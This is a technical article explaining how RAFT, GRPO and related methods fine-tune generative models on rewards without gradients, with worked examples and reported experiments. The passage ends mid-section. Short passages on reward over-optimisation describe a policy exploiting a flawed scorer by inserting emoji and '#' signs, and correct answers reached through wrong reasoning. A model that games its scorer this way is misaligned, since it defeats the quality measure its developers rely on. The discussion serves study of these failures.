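# Fine-tuning generative models on non-differentiable rewards: RAFT, GRPO and DPO compared

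## Training on a score that has no gradient

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images, molecules or other objects, usually in response to an input called a prompt. Developers first train the model to imitate a large body of examples. They often then want its outputs to have a more specific quality, such as answers that are correct, pictures that people like or proteins that fold. If a test can give each finished output a number for that quality, a second round of training, called fine-tuning, can push the model towards outputs with higher numbers. The number is the reward, and whatever assigns it is the scorer. Many scorers return only the reward, with no gradient, meaning no information about which small change would have raised it. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) are three common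 ways of training on such a score.

### The model as a policy

All three methods treat the model as a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt x, it produces the output y with probability p(y|x). A model in this role is called a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. A language model generates its output as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in it. For example, a three-token reply whose tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09. Programs work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum.

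Fine-tuning changes the network's weights θ, and so changes the probabilities of its outputs. Raising log p(y|x) for a chosen output y is ordinary supervised training on that output. Because the probabilities of all outputs sum to one, the total probability of the others must fall. The training step doesn't control exactly which ones fall, since all outputs share the same weights, and an output similar to y may well become more likely too. Lowering an output's probability is the same step with the sign reversed. RAFT, GRPO and DPO are all rules for which log-probabilities to raise or lower, and by how much.

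### Where the gradient breaks off

If the reward were a smooth function of the output, and the output a smooth function of the weights, the chain rule would give the direction to move each weight. But smoothness can fail at several steps between the weights and the reward.

A score most clearly lacks a gradient when it comes from a program, a simulator or a closed model that returns only a rating. *DSO* (Li, Zheng et al., 2025) fine-tuned a model that turns a photograph into a 3D object. The reward was 1 if the object stood under gravity in a physics simulator and 0 if it fell. Differentiating that reward would not help much even if the simulator allowed it. An object that nearly stands gets the same 0 as one that topples at once, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Differentiable simulators exist, and earlier work used them with smoother measures of stability, but they are slower and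 less numerically stable than ordinary simulators.

With text, the gradient is lost earlier, when the language model picks a token at each position. Tokens are discrete, so this choice can't be adjusted slightly, even if the scorer is a differentiable neural network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as the reason people usually turn to reinforcement learning here. One workaround, the Gumbel-Softmax approximation, replaces the hard choice of token with a smooth blend, but the scorer must then be differentiable too, as Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProteinZero*.

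In this literature, a "non-differentiable" reward can be one with no gradient or one whose gradient takes too much memory or time to compute. *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of large learned scorers, which take a great deal of memory and computing time to differentiate through. In a more extreme example from chemistry, *Reinforcement learning amortizes transition-state physics into one-step flow models*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose transition states, the fleeting arrangements of atoms at the top of the energy barrier between reactants and products. Part of their reward depends on the curvature of the energy surface, which is a second derivative, so its gradient would need third derivatives.

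### Learned, exact and physical scorers

A learned scorer is a neural network trained to predict some quality, most often human preference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Athene-RM-8B, which takes a user's request and a model's reply and returns a single number for the reply's quality. For mathematics problems, the paper instead used an exact checker, a program that tests whether an output is correct. This checker, Math-Verify, compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

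An exact checker can reject a right answer in an odd format, or pass a right answer that rests on bad reasoning. Unlike an exact checker, a learned scorer gets less accurate as the outputs get stranger. This can lead to reward over-optimisation, in which the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls.

A physical scorer rates an output by a simulation or a physics-based calculation, like the gravity test above. Many scorers that are treated as physical are faster substitutes, often learned ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that designs amino-acid sequences to fold into a given shape. The standard tools for checking such designs, AlphaFold for structure and FoldX for stability, take minutes to hours per protein. The team replaced them with ESMFold, a faster neural network that predicts structure, and a stability estimate built from the likelihoods of a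 protein model. Scoring became 26 to 87 times faster, depending on the length of the protein, and training time fell from months to days. On one benchmark, the stability estimate correlates with laboratory measurements at 0.60 to 0.62, so it accounts for a little over a third of the variation, which makes it useful but much less accurate than a measurement.

Li, Sun and colleagues made a similar trade in their chemistry work. During training, they scored candidates with machine-learned force fields or a simplified quantum method instead of density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-chemical calculation. DFT took a median of 1.6 seconds to evaluate energy and forces once, too slow for scoring every candidate. They then graded the trained model with DFT and found smaller residual forces and energy errors than before the reward training. A check against a scorer not used in training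 is worth looking for in any result that relies on a substitute.

### The usual objective and its solution

Expected reward on its own makes a poor target. A policy that maximised it perfectly would put all its probability on whichever output scores highest, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) show in *RAFT*. Most work therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model that usually dates from before this training:

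J = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p ‖ p_ref )

Here E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward of outputs sampled from the policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the same outputs, of log p(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x), measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The developer picks β, a positive number that sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

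Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs similar to those on which a learned scorer is accurate, and it keeps them varied by preventing the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason is much weaker when the scorer is an exact checker.

The work on proteins and on 3D objects uses the same objective, and so does *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which concerns image generators. RAFT in its plainest form has a different objective, because Dong and colleagues start from expected reward alone and treat the KL term as optional.

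The objective has an exact solution:

p_opt(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimal policy, p_opt, gives each output its probability under the reference model, multiplied by the exponential of reward over β and divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this formula for the reward gives r = β log( p_opt / p_ref ) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into J gives, for a single prompt, J = β log Z(x) − β · KL( p ‖ p_opt ). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero and equals zero only when the policy is p_opt, so p_opt maximizes J.

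The formula also shows the effect of β. For any two outputs, the solution multiplies their relative odds under the reference model by exp(difference in reward / β). At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. At β = 0.01, the same lead multiplies them by about 22,000. An output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so the objective only reweights outputs that the reference model can already generate.

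Nobody can compute Z(x) for a realistic model because it is a sum over all possible replies. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different replies of 100 tokens. Training therefore has to use samples to approach the solution.

### Getting a gradient from samples

The standard tool is the score-function identity. ("Score" here is a term from statistics for the gradient of a log-probability, and has nothing to do with the scorer.) It reads:

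∇E[ r(x, y) ] = E[ ( r(x, y) − b ) · ∇ log p(y|x) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights θ and b is any constant. Leave b aside for a moment. The expected reward is a sum, over all outputs, of probability times reward. The reward of a given output does not depend on the weights, so the gradient acts only on the probability. The rule for differentiating a logarithm says that ∇p equals p · ∇ log p, and with this substitution the sum turns back into an average over the policy's own samples. In practice, then, one samples some outputs, scores them, computes the gradient of each output's log-probability in the usual way, multiplies it by the reward and averages. The scorer supplies a number and nobody needs to look inside it.

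The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the idea to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was working on the design of stable nuclear reactors. In machine learning it is usually called REINFORCE, after a 1992 algorithm.

The constant b, called the baseline, doesn't change the expected gradient, because the average of ∇ log p(y|x) over the policy's own outputs is zero, but it strongly affects the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a scorer gave 100 to every output. The true gradient would be zero, since no output is better than any other. Without a baseline, every sample would push its own log-probability up with a weight of 100, and these pushes would cancel only over a very large number of samples. Setting b to 100 removes this noise. Real scores vary between outputs, but the average reward is a sensible baseline for the same reason.

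The main drawback of a method that works with any scorer is noise. In the survey's simple tests, the score-function estimate was often noisier than the chain-rule gradient, though not for every function. The method also requires log p(y|x) to be computable and differentiable, even though the scorer need not be differentiable. Computing log p(y|x) is routine for language models. For diffusion and flow models, the usual kinds of image generator, Passaro and colleagues note that the probability of a finished sample is intractable, so methods for these models need a substitute for it.

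### Fresh samples and stale ones

The identity holds for outputs sampled from the current policy. After a single update, the policy has changed slightly and the old samples are slightly out of date. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the ways of handling this with one number, s, the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. Online training has s = 1, with new outputs from the current policy at every step. Offline training never refreshes the sampling model, so all the outputs date from before training starts. Semi-online training lies in between, and their experiments used s = 5, 10 and 100.

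Fresh samples take time to generate, and each one must be scored. Li, Zheng and colleagues judged online training infeasible for their 3D model because scoring each sample meant converting the model's internal representation into a solid shape and then running a simulation, so they scored a fixed collection of objects beforehand. However, a policy can learn from a fixed dataset only to the extent that the dataset covers the outputs a good policy would produce, and Dong and colleagues argue that the vast number of possible outputs makes such coverage very hard to get.

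How often to resample is a separate choice from how to turn rewards into an update. DPO can run offline, online or anywhere between, while GRPO normally needs outputs from the current policy or a very recent one. People tend to run DPO offline and GRPO online, so a comparison that keeps those settings varies both the sampling schedule and the update rule. If GRPO wins, the result may owe more to the fresh samples than to its update rule.

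### Three methods and four samples

RAFT (Dong et al., 2023) samples K outputs for each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model on it. DPO (Rafailov et al., 2023) trains on preference pairs (two outputs for the same prompt, one marked as better) with a loss in which the intractable normalizing constant Z(x) cancels out. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in its work on mathematical reasoning, samples K outputs for each prompt and raises or lowers each one's probability according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

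RAFT's basic recipe was not new. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it rejection sampling and describes it as a popular baseline that several well-known language-model projects used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO the dominant reinforcement learning method for language models and the default in most open-source frameworks for this kind of training.

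Suppose a policy samples four outputs for one prompt (K = 4), and the scorer gives them 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The middle two scores are only 0.1 apart, while the best and worst are each 0.3 from the nearest score. RAFT, GRPO and DPO can all start from these four scores, but each computes a different update from them.

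## Keeping the best of K samples: RAFT

### The loop

In each round of RAFT, Dong and colleagues draw a batch of prompts and sample K outputs for each from the current policy. They score every output and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt. Then they fine-tune the policy on the kept outputs by maximum likelihood (ordinary supervised training). They repeat this with the updated policy until the average reward stops rising.

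In the four-sample example, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the 0.9 output gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. The 0.6 output is above the group's average of 0.55, but it counts for no more than the 0.2 output. The update would be the same if the top output had scored 0.61 or 90, because only the order of the scores matters, not their scale. The training step also never directly lowers the probability of a bad output, which becomes less likely only as a side effect of making the top output more likely.

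To add a KL penalty, a developer can replace each reward r with r − β log( p / p_ref ) before ranking the outputs. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy produces the output with reward 0.9 about 55 times as often as the reference model does, a log-ratio of 4. Its adjusted score is then 0.5. If the output with reward 0.6 is equally likely under both models, its score stays at 0.6, so RAFT selects it instead.

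With an exact checker, several outputs often tie for the top score. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) use the variant that keeps every correct output and drops the rest. This tilts training towards problems the policy can already solve. At K = 4, a prompt the policy solves 90% of the time supplies 3.6 training examples on average, and one it solves 10% of the time supplies 0.4. If the trainer kept at most one correct output per prompt, the easy prompt would almost always supply an example and the hard prompt would supply one about a third of the time.

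### What the selection does to the distribution

Let F(t) be the probability that one output from the sampling policy scores t or less. The best of K outputs scores t or less only if all K of them do. The outputs are independent, so this has probability F(t)^K.

The value of F at an output's reward is the output's quantile, so a typical output has a quantile of 0.5. For the best of K, the average quantile is K/(K+1), which is 0.8 at K = 4 and 0.985 at K = 64. This is because, if we sample one more output, each of the K+1 outputs is equally likely to be the best, so the new one beats the best of the first K with probability 1/(K+1) and scores below it with probability K/(K+1). Ties lower the figure, and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that K/(K+1) is an upper limit on how often the best of K beats a single sample, counting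 a tie as half a win.

If ties are negligible, selection multiplies each output's probability by K · F^(K−1), where F is the probability that a random sample has a lower reward. No output can therefore become more than K times as likely in one round. At K = 4, the best outputs become four times as likely, the median output half as likely, and an output at the tenth percentile 1/250 as likely.

This reweighting has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, p_ref · exp( r/β ) / Z. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-K sampling is the exact solution of that problem when the reward is log F and β is 1/(K−1). Plain RAFT has no explicit penalty, but choosing K = 4 amounts to setting β to 1/3 for one round, and choosing K = 64 to setting it to 1/63. Because the reward is logarithmic in F, moving from the 10th to the 50th percentile adds 1.6, while moving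 from the 90th to the 99th adds only about 0.1. Best-of-K selection therefore does more to avoid poor outputs than to separate good ones from excellent ones.

The distance from the sampling policy follows from the same factor. The KL divergence is the average of log( K · F^(K−1) ) over the selected outputs, or log K + (K−1) · E[ log F ]. For the best of K, log F averages −1/K, so

KL = log K − (K−1)/K

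This comes to 0.64 nats at K = 4 and 3.17 nats at K = 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers quoted it as exact. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that equality holds when there are infinitely many possible outputs, each has a different reward, and the reward distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. In practice, the formula is close when the K samples are very unlikely to include a repeat and the scorer rarely gives ties. Long replies rated by a learned scorer usually meet both conditions.

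The formula overstates the divergence when a few outputs hold most of the probability. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. For any K, selection can at most put all the probability on the better one, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 at K = 64 and keeps growing. They found a smaller gap in a real language model on prompts that allow little variation, such as "What is the capital of France?", where the formula was already loose at about 20 samples. An exact checker also makes the formula overstate the divergence, because it creates ties. If a fraction q of the policy's outputs is correct, and selection picks at random among the correct ones, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/q).

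### Why repeating the loop should work so well

A single round can make the policy only as good as best-of-K sampling from the model it started with, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out. But the next round starts from the improved policy. If the policy imitates the selected distribution perfectly, its rewards now have the distribution F^K, and selecting the best of K from it gives (F^K)^K. After m rounds the distribution is F^(K^m). The number of samples grows by K per round, while the size of the equivalent selection is multiplied by K:

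| Rounds at K = 4 | Samples per prompt, in total | Equivalent to | Average quantile | KL from the start, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | best of 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 8 | best of 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 12 | best of 64 | 0.985 | 3.17 |
| 4 | 16 | best of 256 | 0.996 | 4.55 |

Three rounds thus match best-of-64 with 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. The saving comes entirely from the training between rounds, which must make the model's samples as good as those selected in the previous round.

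In practice, training transfers much less of the gain from selection to the policy. Each prompt supplies only one selected output, so the policy's approximation of the full best-of-K distribution depends on generalising across prompts. Any errors carry into the next round, which samples from the resulting policy. The loss function is also a weakness, because maximum likelihood on selected outputs minimises the KL divergence from the best-of-K distribution to the policy. This heavily penalises a policy for missing selected outputs but only lightly penalises leftover probability on poor ones. In a news summarisation experiment with K = 8, Sessa and colleagues found that a policy trained only to imitate selected outputs earned less reward than one whose loss also included the reverse KL divergence, which penalises producing outputs that best-of-8 would rarely select.

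They also tested whether iterating helps. Runs that imitated the best of 4, 8 or 16 samples from a fixed starting model levelled off, and did so sooner with smaller K. Runs that imitated the best of only 2 or 4 samples, but from a model refreshed every 1,000 training steps, kept improving. All of these runs used the combined loss, so they are stronger evidence for iterating than for RAFT's particular way of imitating.

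### The experiments of 2023

Dong and colleagues first tested RAFT on dialogue, using the language model LLaMA-7B and a dataset of conversations in which people had marked the better of two replies. They started by fine-tuning the model on the preferred replies. They also trained a scorer with 3 billion parameters, which matched the human choice about 75% of the time. Each RAFT round used 2,048 prompts. They compared RAFT with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning method for language models. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and uses its predictions as a baseline.

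| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity | Reply length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.77 | 3.78 | 145 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.1 | 2.08 | 4.16 | 128 |
| PPO, KL penalty 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 | 125 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 146 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 156 |

Perplexity here measures how poorly a model predicts the human-preferred replies, so lower is better. RAFT worsened it less than PPO did at a similar reward. RAFT's lead in reward depends on K, and with 8 samples per prompt it did no better than PPO with the weaker penalty. The two methods also trained different weights. PPO needs the policy, the reference model, the critic and the scorer in memory together, and full training ran out of memory, so the team trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA). RAFT needs only one model in memory at a time, and with it the team updated the whole network. The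 lower memory use is a real practical advantage for RAFT, but because the trained weights differed, it is unclear how much of the difference in reward comes from the update rule.

The team also asked GPT-4 and seven human raters to compare replies to 100 prompts. Against PPO with the weaker penalty, GPT-4 preferred RAFT at K = 32 by 69 to 28. The human raters preferred it by 44 to 32 with 24 ties, a margin that could be due to chance. RAFT's longer replies may have swayed GPT-4 or the human raters. RAFT was clearly faster, taking 5 to 7 hours depending on K, while the fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours.

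More samples per prompt increased the reward, with diminishing returns. At a slightly lower sampling temperature (a setting that makes outputs less varied), the reward rose from 2.18 at K = 8 to 2.25 at K = 16 and 2.33 at K = 32. Adding the optional KL penalty at K = 8 kept the policy closer to its starting point. At its largest setting, the penalty lowered the reward from 2.14 to 2.03 and hardly affected perplexity.

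In the same experiments, the best of 8 samples from the starting model had an average reward of 2.48, and the best of 32 averaged 3.43. One round of perfect imitation would have brought the policy to those levels, but after 10 to 18 actual rounds, the policies reached only 2.14 and 2.29 on test prompts. RAFT achieved most of the benefit of best-of-8 sampling while generating one sample per reply, but came nowhere near the best-of-8^15 reward that the formula would suggest.

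The second set of experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model. It had learned to generate 256 × 256 pixel images early in its training but had largely lost the ability afterwards. Dong and colleagues tried to restore it using ten one-word prompts, such as "airplane" and "frog", and a learned scorer that rates how attractive an image is. They kept one image in 20. Image quality recovered, both for the training prompts and for names of objects not used in the training. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method built for diffusion models, reached similar scores but took 415 minutes on a single graphics processor, compared with 8.4 for RAFT. This fiftyfold difference comes from one narrow task, in which the model only had to recover a lost ability. The paper also describes a test at 512 × 512 pixels that rewarded images for matching their prompts, but it includes only example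 pictures from that test and no comparable measurements.

### RAFT++

Each round of RAFT can take several gradient steps on the same batch, so every step after the first uses samples from a slightly outdated version of the model. Xiong and colleagues correct for this with two techniques from PPO, importance sampling and clipping, and call the result RAFT++.

One device is the importance ratio. For each token in a kept output, s is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. RAFT++ maximises the average of

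min( s, clip( s, 1−ε, 1+ε ) )

over the tokens, where clip() holds s between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. The gradient of s is s · ∇ log p. At the first step every ratio is 1, and each token gets the same push as in ordinary maximum likelihood. Later, tokens whose probability has risen get a somewhat stronger push. The clipping stops this from running away: once a token is more than 20% likelier than when it was sampled, the expression is constant and the token has no further gradient. The lower limit never takes effect, because the minimum selects s itself whenever s is below 1−ε.

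The ratios need to be clipped. When Xiong and colleagues trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with an exact checker and four outputs per problem, RAFT with unclipped ratios did worse than plain RAFT. They attribute this to ratios far from 1, which are rare but cause large, destabilising updates. Adding both the ratios and clipping raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from plain RAFT's 52.3% to 56.1%, very close to GRPO's.

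The upper limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never become 20% likelier, so the limit never affects it. But a token that starts at 0.01 stops being reinforced once its probability passes 0.012. The limit therefore holds back unusual choices of word or reasoning step, even when they led to a correct answer. Xiong and colleagues tested a higher limit on a smaller Llama model, raising it from 1.2 to 1.28. The policy produced more varied outputs and overtook standard RAFT++ later in training.

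### STaR and ReST

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used a similar loop. It had a language model write out its reasoning for each question, fine-tuned on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated. It took only one answer per question, which the model generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. Each round also restarted from the original model to avoid overfitting, whereas RAFT continues from the latest one. On a test of common-sense questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

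Zelikman and colleagues also connect the procedure to the score-function identity. If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and the baseline is zero, then wrong outputs contribute nothing to the gradient and correct ones have a weight of 1. Training on every correct output therefore follows the plain policy gradient as long as the samples come from the current model. RAFT differs in that it takes several steps per batch and, when rewards are graded, keeps only the top-scoring samples.

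Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, selected samples by a score threshold instead of a ranking. ReST samples a large dataset from the policy, then fine-tunes several times on the samples that pass the threshold, raising it each time. With thresholds of 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7, the four-sample example would supply three outputs, then two, then one. A threshold can leave a hard prompt with no training examples, while RAFT always keeps one. Using the same threshold for every prompt also requires a score of 0.6 to mean the same for each, which is doubtful if the scorer was trained only on comparisons between replies to the same prompt.

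*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes all of these methods as forms of expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between reweighting samples and refitting a model to them. Its own version keeps correct outputs and, like STaR, restarts from the base model each round. Restarting did about as well on the training task as continuing from the latest model, and much better on related tasks. Gains shrank after a couple of rounds instead of compounding steadily as F^(K^m) implies, perhaps because the policy was overfitting to a small set of problems (7,500 in mathematics and 2,342 in programming).

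### Where selection fails

RAFT trains on the highest-scoring output in each group, even if every output is bad. If the four scores were 0.02, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.09, it would give the last output the same full weight as it gave the one that scored 0.9. An exact checker avoids this because a group with no correct output contributes nothing, but then the policy learns nothing from the hardest prompts. At a success rate of 1%, 96% of groups of four contain no correct output, and neither do more than half of groups of 64. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop stopped solving new problems for this reason. They responded with a method they call rationalisation, in which the model is shown the right answer, writes reasoning that leads to it, and is then trained on that reasoning with the hint removed. Singh and colleagues tried this and got many more solutions that reached the right answer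 by wrong reasoning, which a checker of final answers cannot catch.

A second weakness is that selecting the highest of K scores favours outputs that the scorer has overrated, and more so as K grows. Suppose all the outputs are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner's score is then too high by about 0.10 on average at K = 4 and by about 0.23 at K = 64. Random errors like these mostly waste samples. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to their rewards, RAFT at K = 32 learned almost as well as without it, while PPO learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward.

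Systematic errors are more dangerous, because every round selects for them again. In an early version of the dialogue experiment, the scorer rated replies with emoji and the # sign too highly, and the policy soon inserted both at random into its replies. The team noticed because the selected outputs quickly became less varied, and they fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected examples before training. RAFT makes such inspection easy because each round's training data is stored in a file. Subtler errors are harder to filter out. In another test, the team trained against weaker scorers and used their 3-billion-parameter scorer's rating as a stand-in for true quality. Under both RAFT and PPO, that rating rose and then fell, while the weak scorer's rating kept rising or levelled off. With RAFT, the fall was steep when the weak scorer had 124 million parameters and much smaller when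 it had 1.3 billion.

Repeated selection narrows the model's outputs even when the scorer is perfect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a softer rule than keeping the best sample, in which an output is picked from a group of K with probability proportional to exp(r). Assuming the model imitates the selected outputs perfectly, the paper proves that repeated rounds drive the reward to its maximum and its variance to zero. In the limit, the policy is the starting distribution restricted to the highest-scoring outputs. When K is very large, t rounds give exactly the optimal policy for a KL penalty of β = 1/t, so each extra round weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*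 (2025) extends the analysis to selectors whose preferences vary, and recovers the same limit when they don't.

Narrowing also slows further improvement. Ferbach and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of exp(r), and if all K outputs are nearly the same, picking the best of them achieves little. Xiong and colleagues saw RAFT++ improve quickly and then slow down once its outputs had become less varied. Mixing data from the original distribution into every round can limit this narrowing. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this keeps the policy within a bounded distance of that distribution while still raising the reward, although according to *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), it only partly restores the lost variety.

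## Scoring each sample against its group: GRPO

Unlike RAFT, GRPO uses all K outputs and the gaps between their scores. It applies the score-function identity directly, with the group's average reward as the baseline.

### Replacing the critic with an average

In the four-sample example, a trainer with no baseline would multiply the four log-probability gradients by 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, which would push up the probability of even the worst output. Subtracting the average of 0.55 changes the weights to −0.35, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.35, and their mean square falls from 0.365 to 0.0625, a factor of nearly six. If the log-probability gradients have similar lengths and are nearly independent of the reward, the variance of the gradient estimate falls by about the same factor.

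Strictly, a baseline must not depend on the output it applies to, but the group's average includes each output's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that an output's reward minus the group average always equals (K−1)/K times the difference between its reward and the other outputs' average reward. The other outputs' average is a valid baseline because it excludes the output's own reward. For example, the output with reward 0.9 beats the average of the other three by 0.467, and three quarters of that is 0.35. Using the group average therefore makes the expected gradient a quarter smaller at K = 4 without changing its direction, and a higher learning rate can compensate.

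PPO's critic predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the critic. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computing time. It is also hard to train, because the scorer usually rates only the finished reply, while the critic has to predict accurately at every token.

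Without a critic, every token in an output gets the same advantage. If a solution has nine sound steps and one fatal error, GRPO penalises all ten equally. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) found that PPO with a critic clearly beat every version without one on four of five standard control tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run. The exception was the short pole-balancing task. The paper suggests that language models are an easier case because the reward comes once, at a clear end point, and the pretrained policy is already strong. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for scorers that rate individual reasoning steps, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the standardised rewards of the steps that end at or after it.

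### The full objective

For one prompt, GRPO maximises

J = (1/K) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ [ min( s · Aᵢ, clip( s, 1−ε, 1+ε ) · Aᵢ ) − β · D ]

where i runs over the K outputs, t runs over the tokens of output i, and Lᵢ is the number of those tokens. The advantage is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean ) / std

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group's rewards. In the four-sample example the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Unlike RAFT, GRPO slightly reinforces the 0.6 output and pushes the 0.2 output down hard.

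The ratio s is the importance ratio from RAFT++, where only the upper clipping limit takes effect. GRPO also has negative advantages, and the lower limit matters for those. At ε = 0.2, a token from a below-average output contributes no further gradient once it is 20% less likely than when it was sampled. If the token has become more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient keeps lowering the token's probability.

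Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio further past a limit, but updates to other tokens change the same weights and can still carry the ratio past either limit. Lian (2025) therefore warns in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that clipping cannot strictly limit how far the policy moves. Clipping also has no effect on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1. DeepSeek's team made only one update per batch of samples, so clipping should have had no effect in their original experiments.

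The last term, D, estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at each token:

D = p_ref / p − log( p_ref / p ) − 1

A simpler estimate would be log( p / p_ref ), which has the right average but is negative whenever the reference model gives the token a higher probability than the policy does. D adds p_ref / p − 1 to this estimate. The added terms average 0 over tokens sampled from the policy, so D has the same average, but it is never negative. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.4, the simple estimate is −0.69 and D is 0.31. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, which keeps it out of the advantages, whereas PPO usually subtracts it from the reward.

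DeepSeek's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, using a learned scorer, 64 outputs per question and β = 0.04. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Many later projects with exact checkers set β to zero. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that such a checker stays accurate however far the policy moves, and that dropping the β term saves the memory and computing time needed for the reference model.

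### Dividing by the spread

Suppose the four outputs had scored 0.52, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.59. The mean is 0.555 and the standard deviation 0.025. The advantages are again −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, so GRPO makes the same update as before, even though the gaps are ten times smaller.

This is convenient when a scorer's scale is arbitrary, since multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the advantages, but it is a problem when the scorer makes errors. If all four outputs were equally good and the scorer's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.025, the differences would be noise, and GRPO would act on them as strongly as on the real differences in the original example. Larger groups allow larger advantages, up to the square root of K−1. If 63 outputs score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the last has an advantage of 7.9, the maximum for K = 64. Lian also warns about groups with nearly identical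 rewards. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this only prevents division by zero unless the constant is close to the size of the scorer's errors.

The danger arises mostly with learned and physical scorers, which give graded rewards. An exact checker that returns 0 or 1 cannot produce a tiny nonzero spread, because the rewards are either all equal or at least one differs by a full point.

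Liu and colleagues propose leaving out the division, one of two changes in their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). The advantages are then −0.35, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.35 in the original example and a tenth as large in the compressed one, so a group whose scores differ little has little influence. The method also works with learned scorers, such as the language model used as a judge in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). But without the division, the scorer's scale matters again, so the learning rate must suit it. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice in reinforcement learning, removes the overall scale without giving every group the same spread.

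### Dividing by the length

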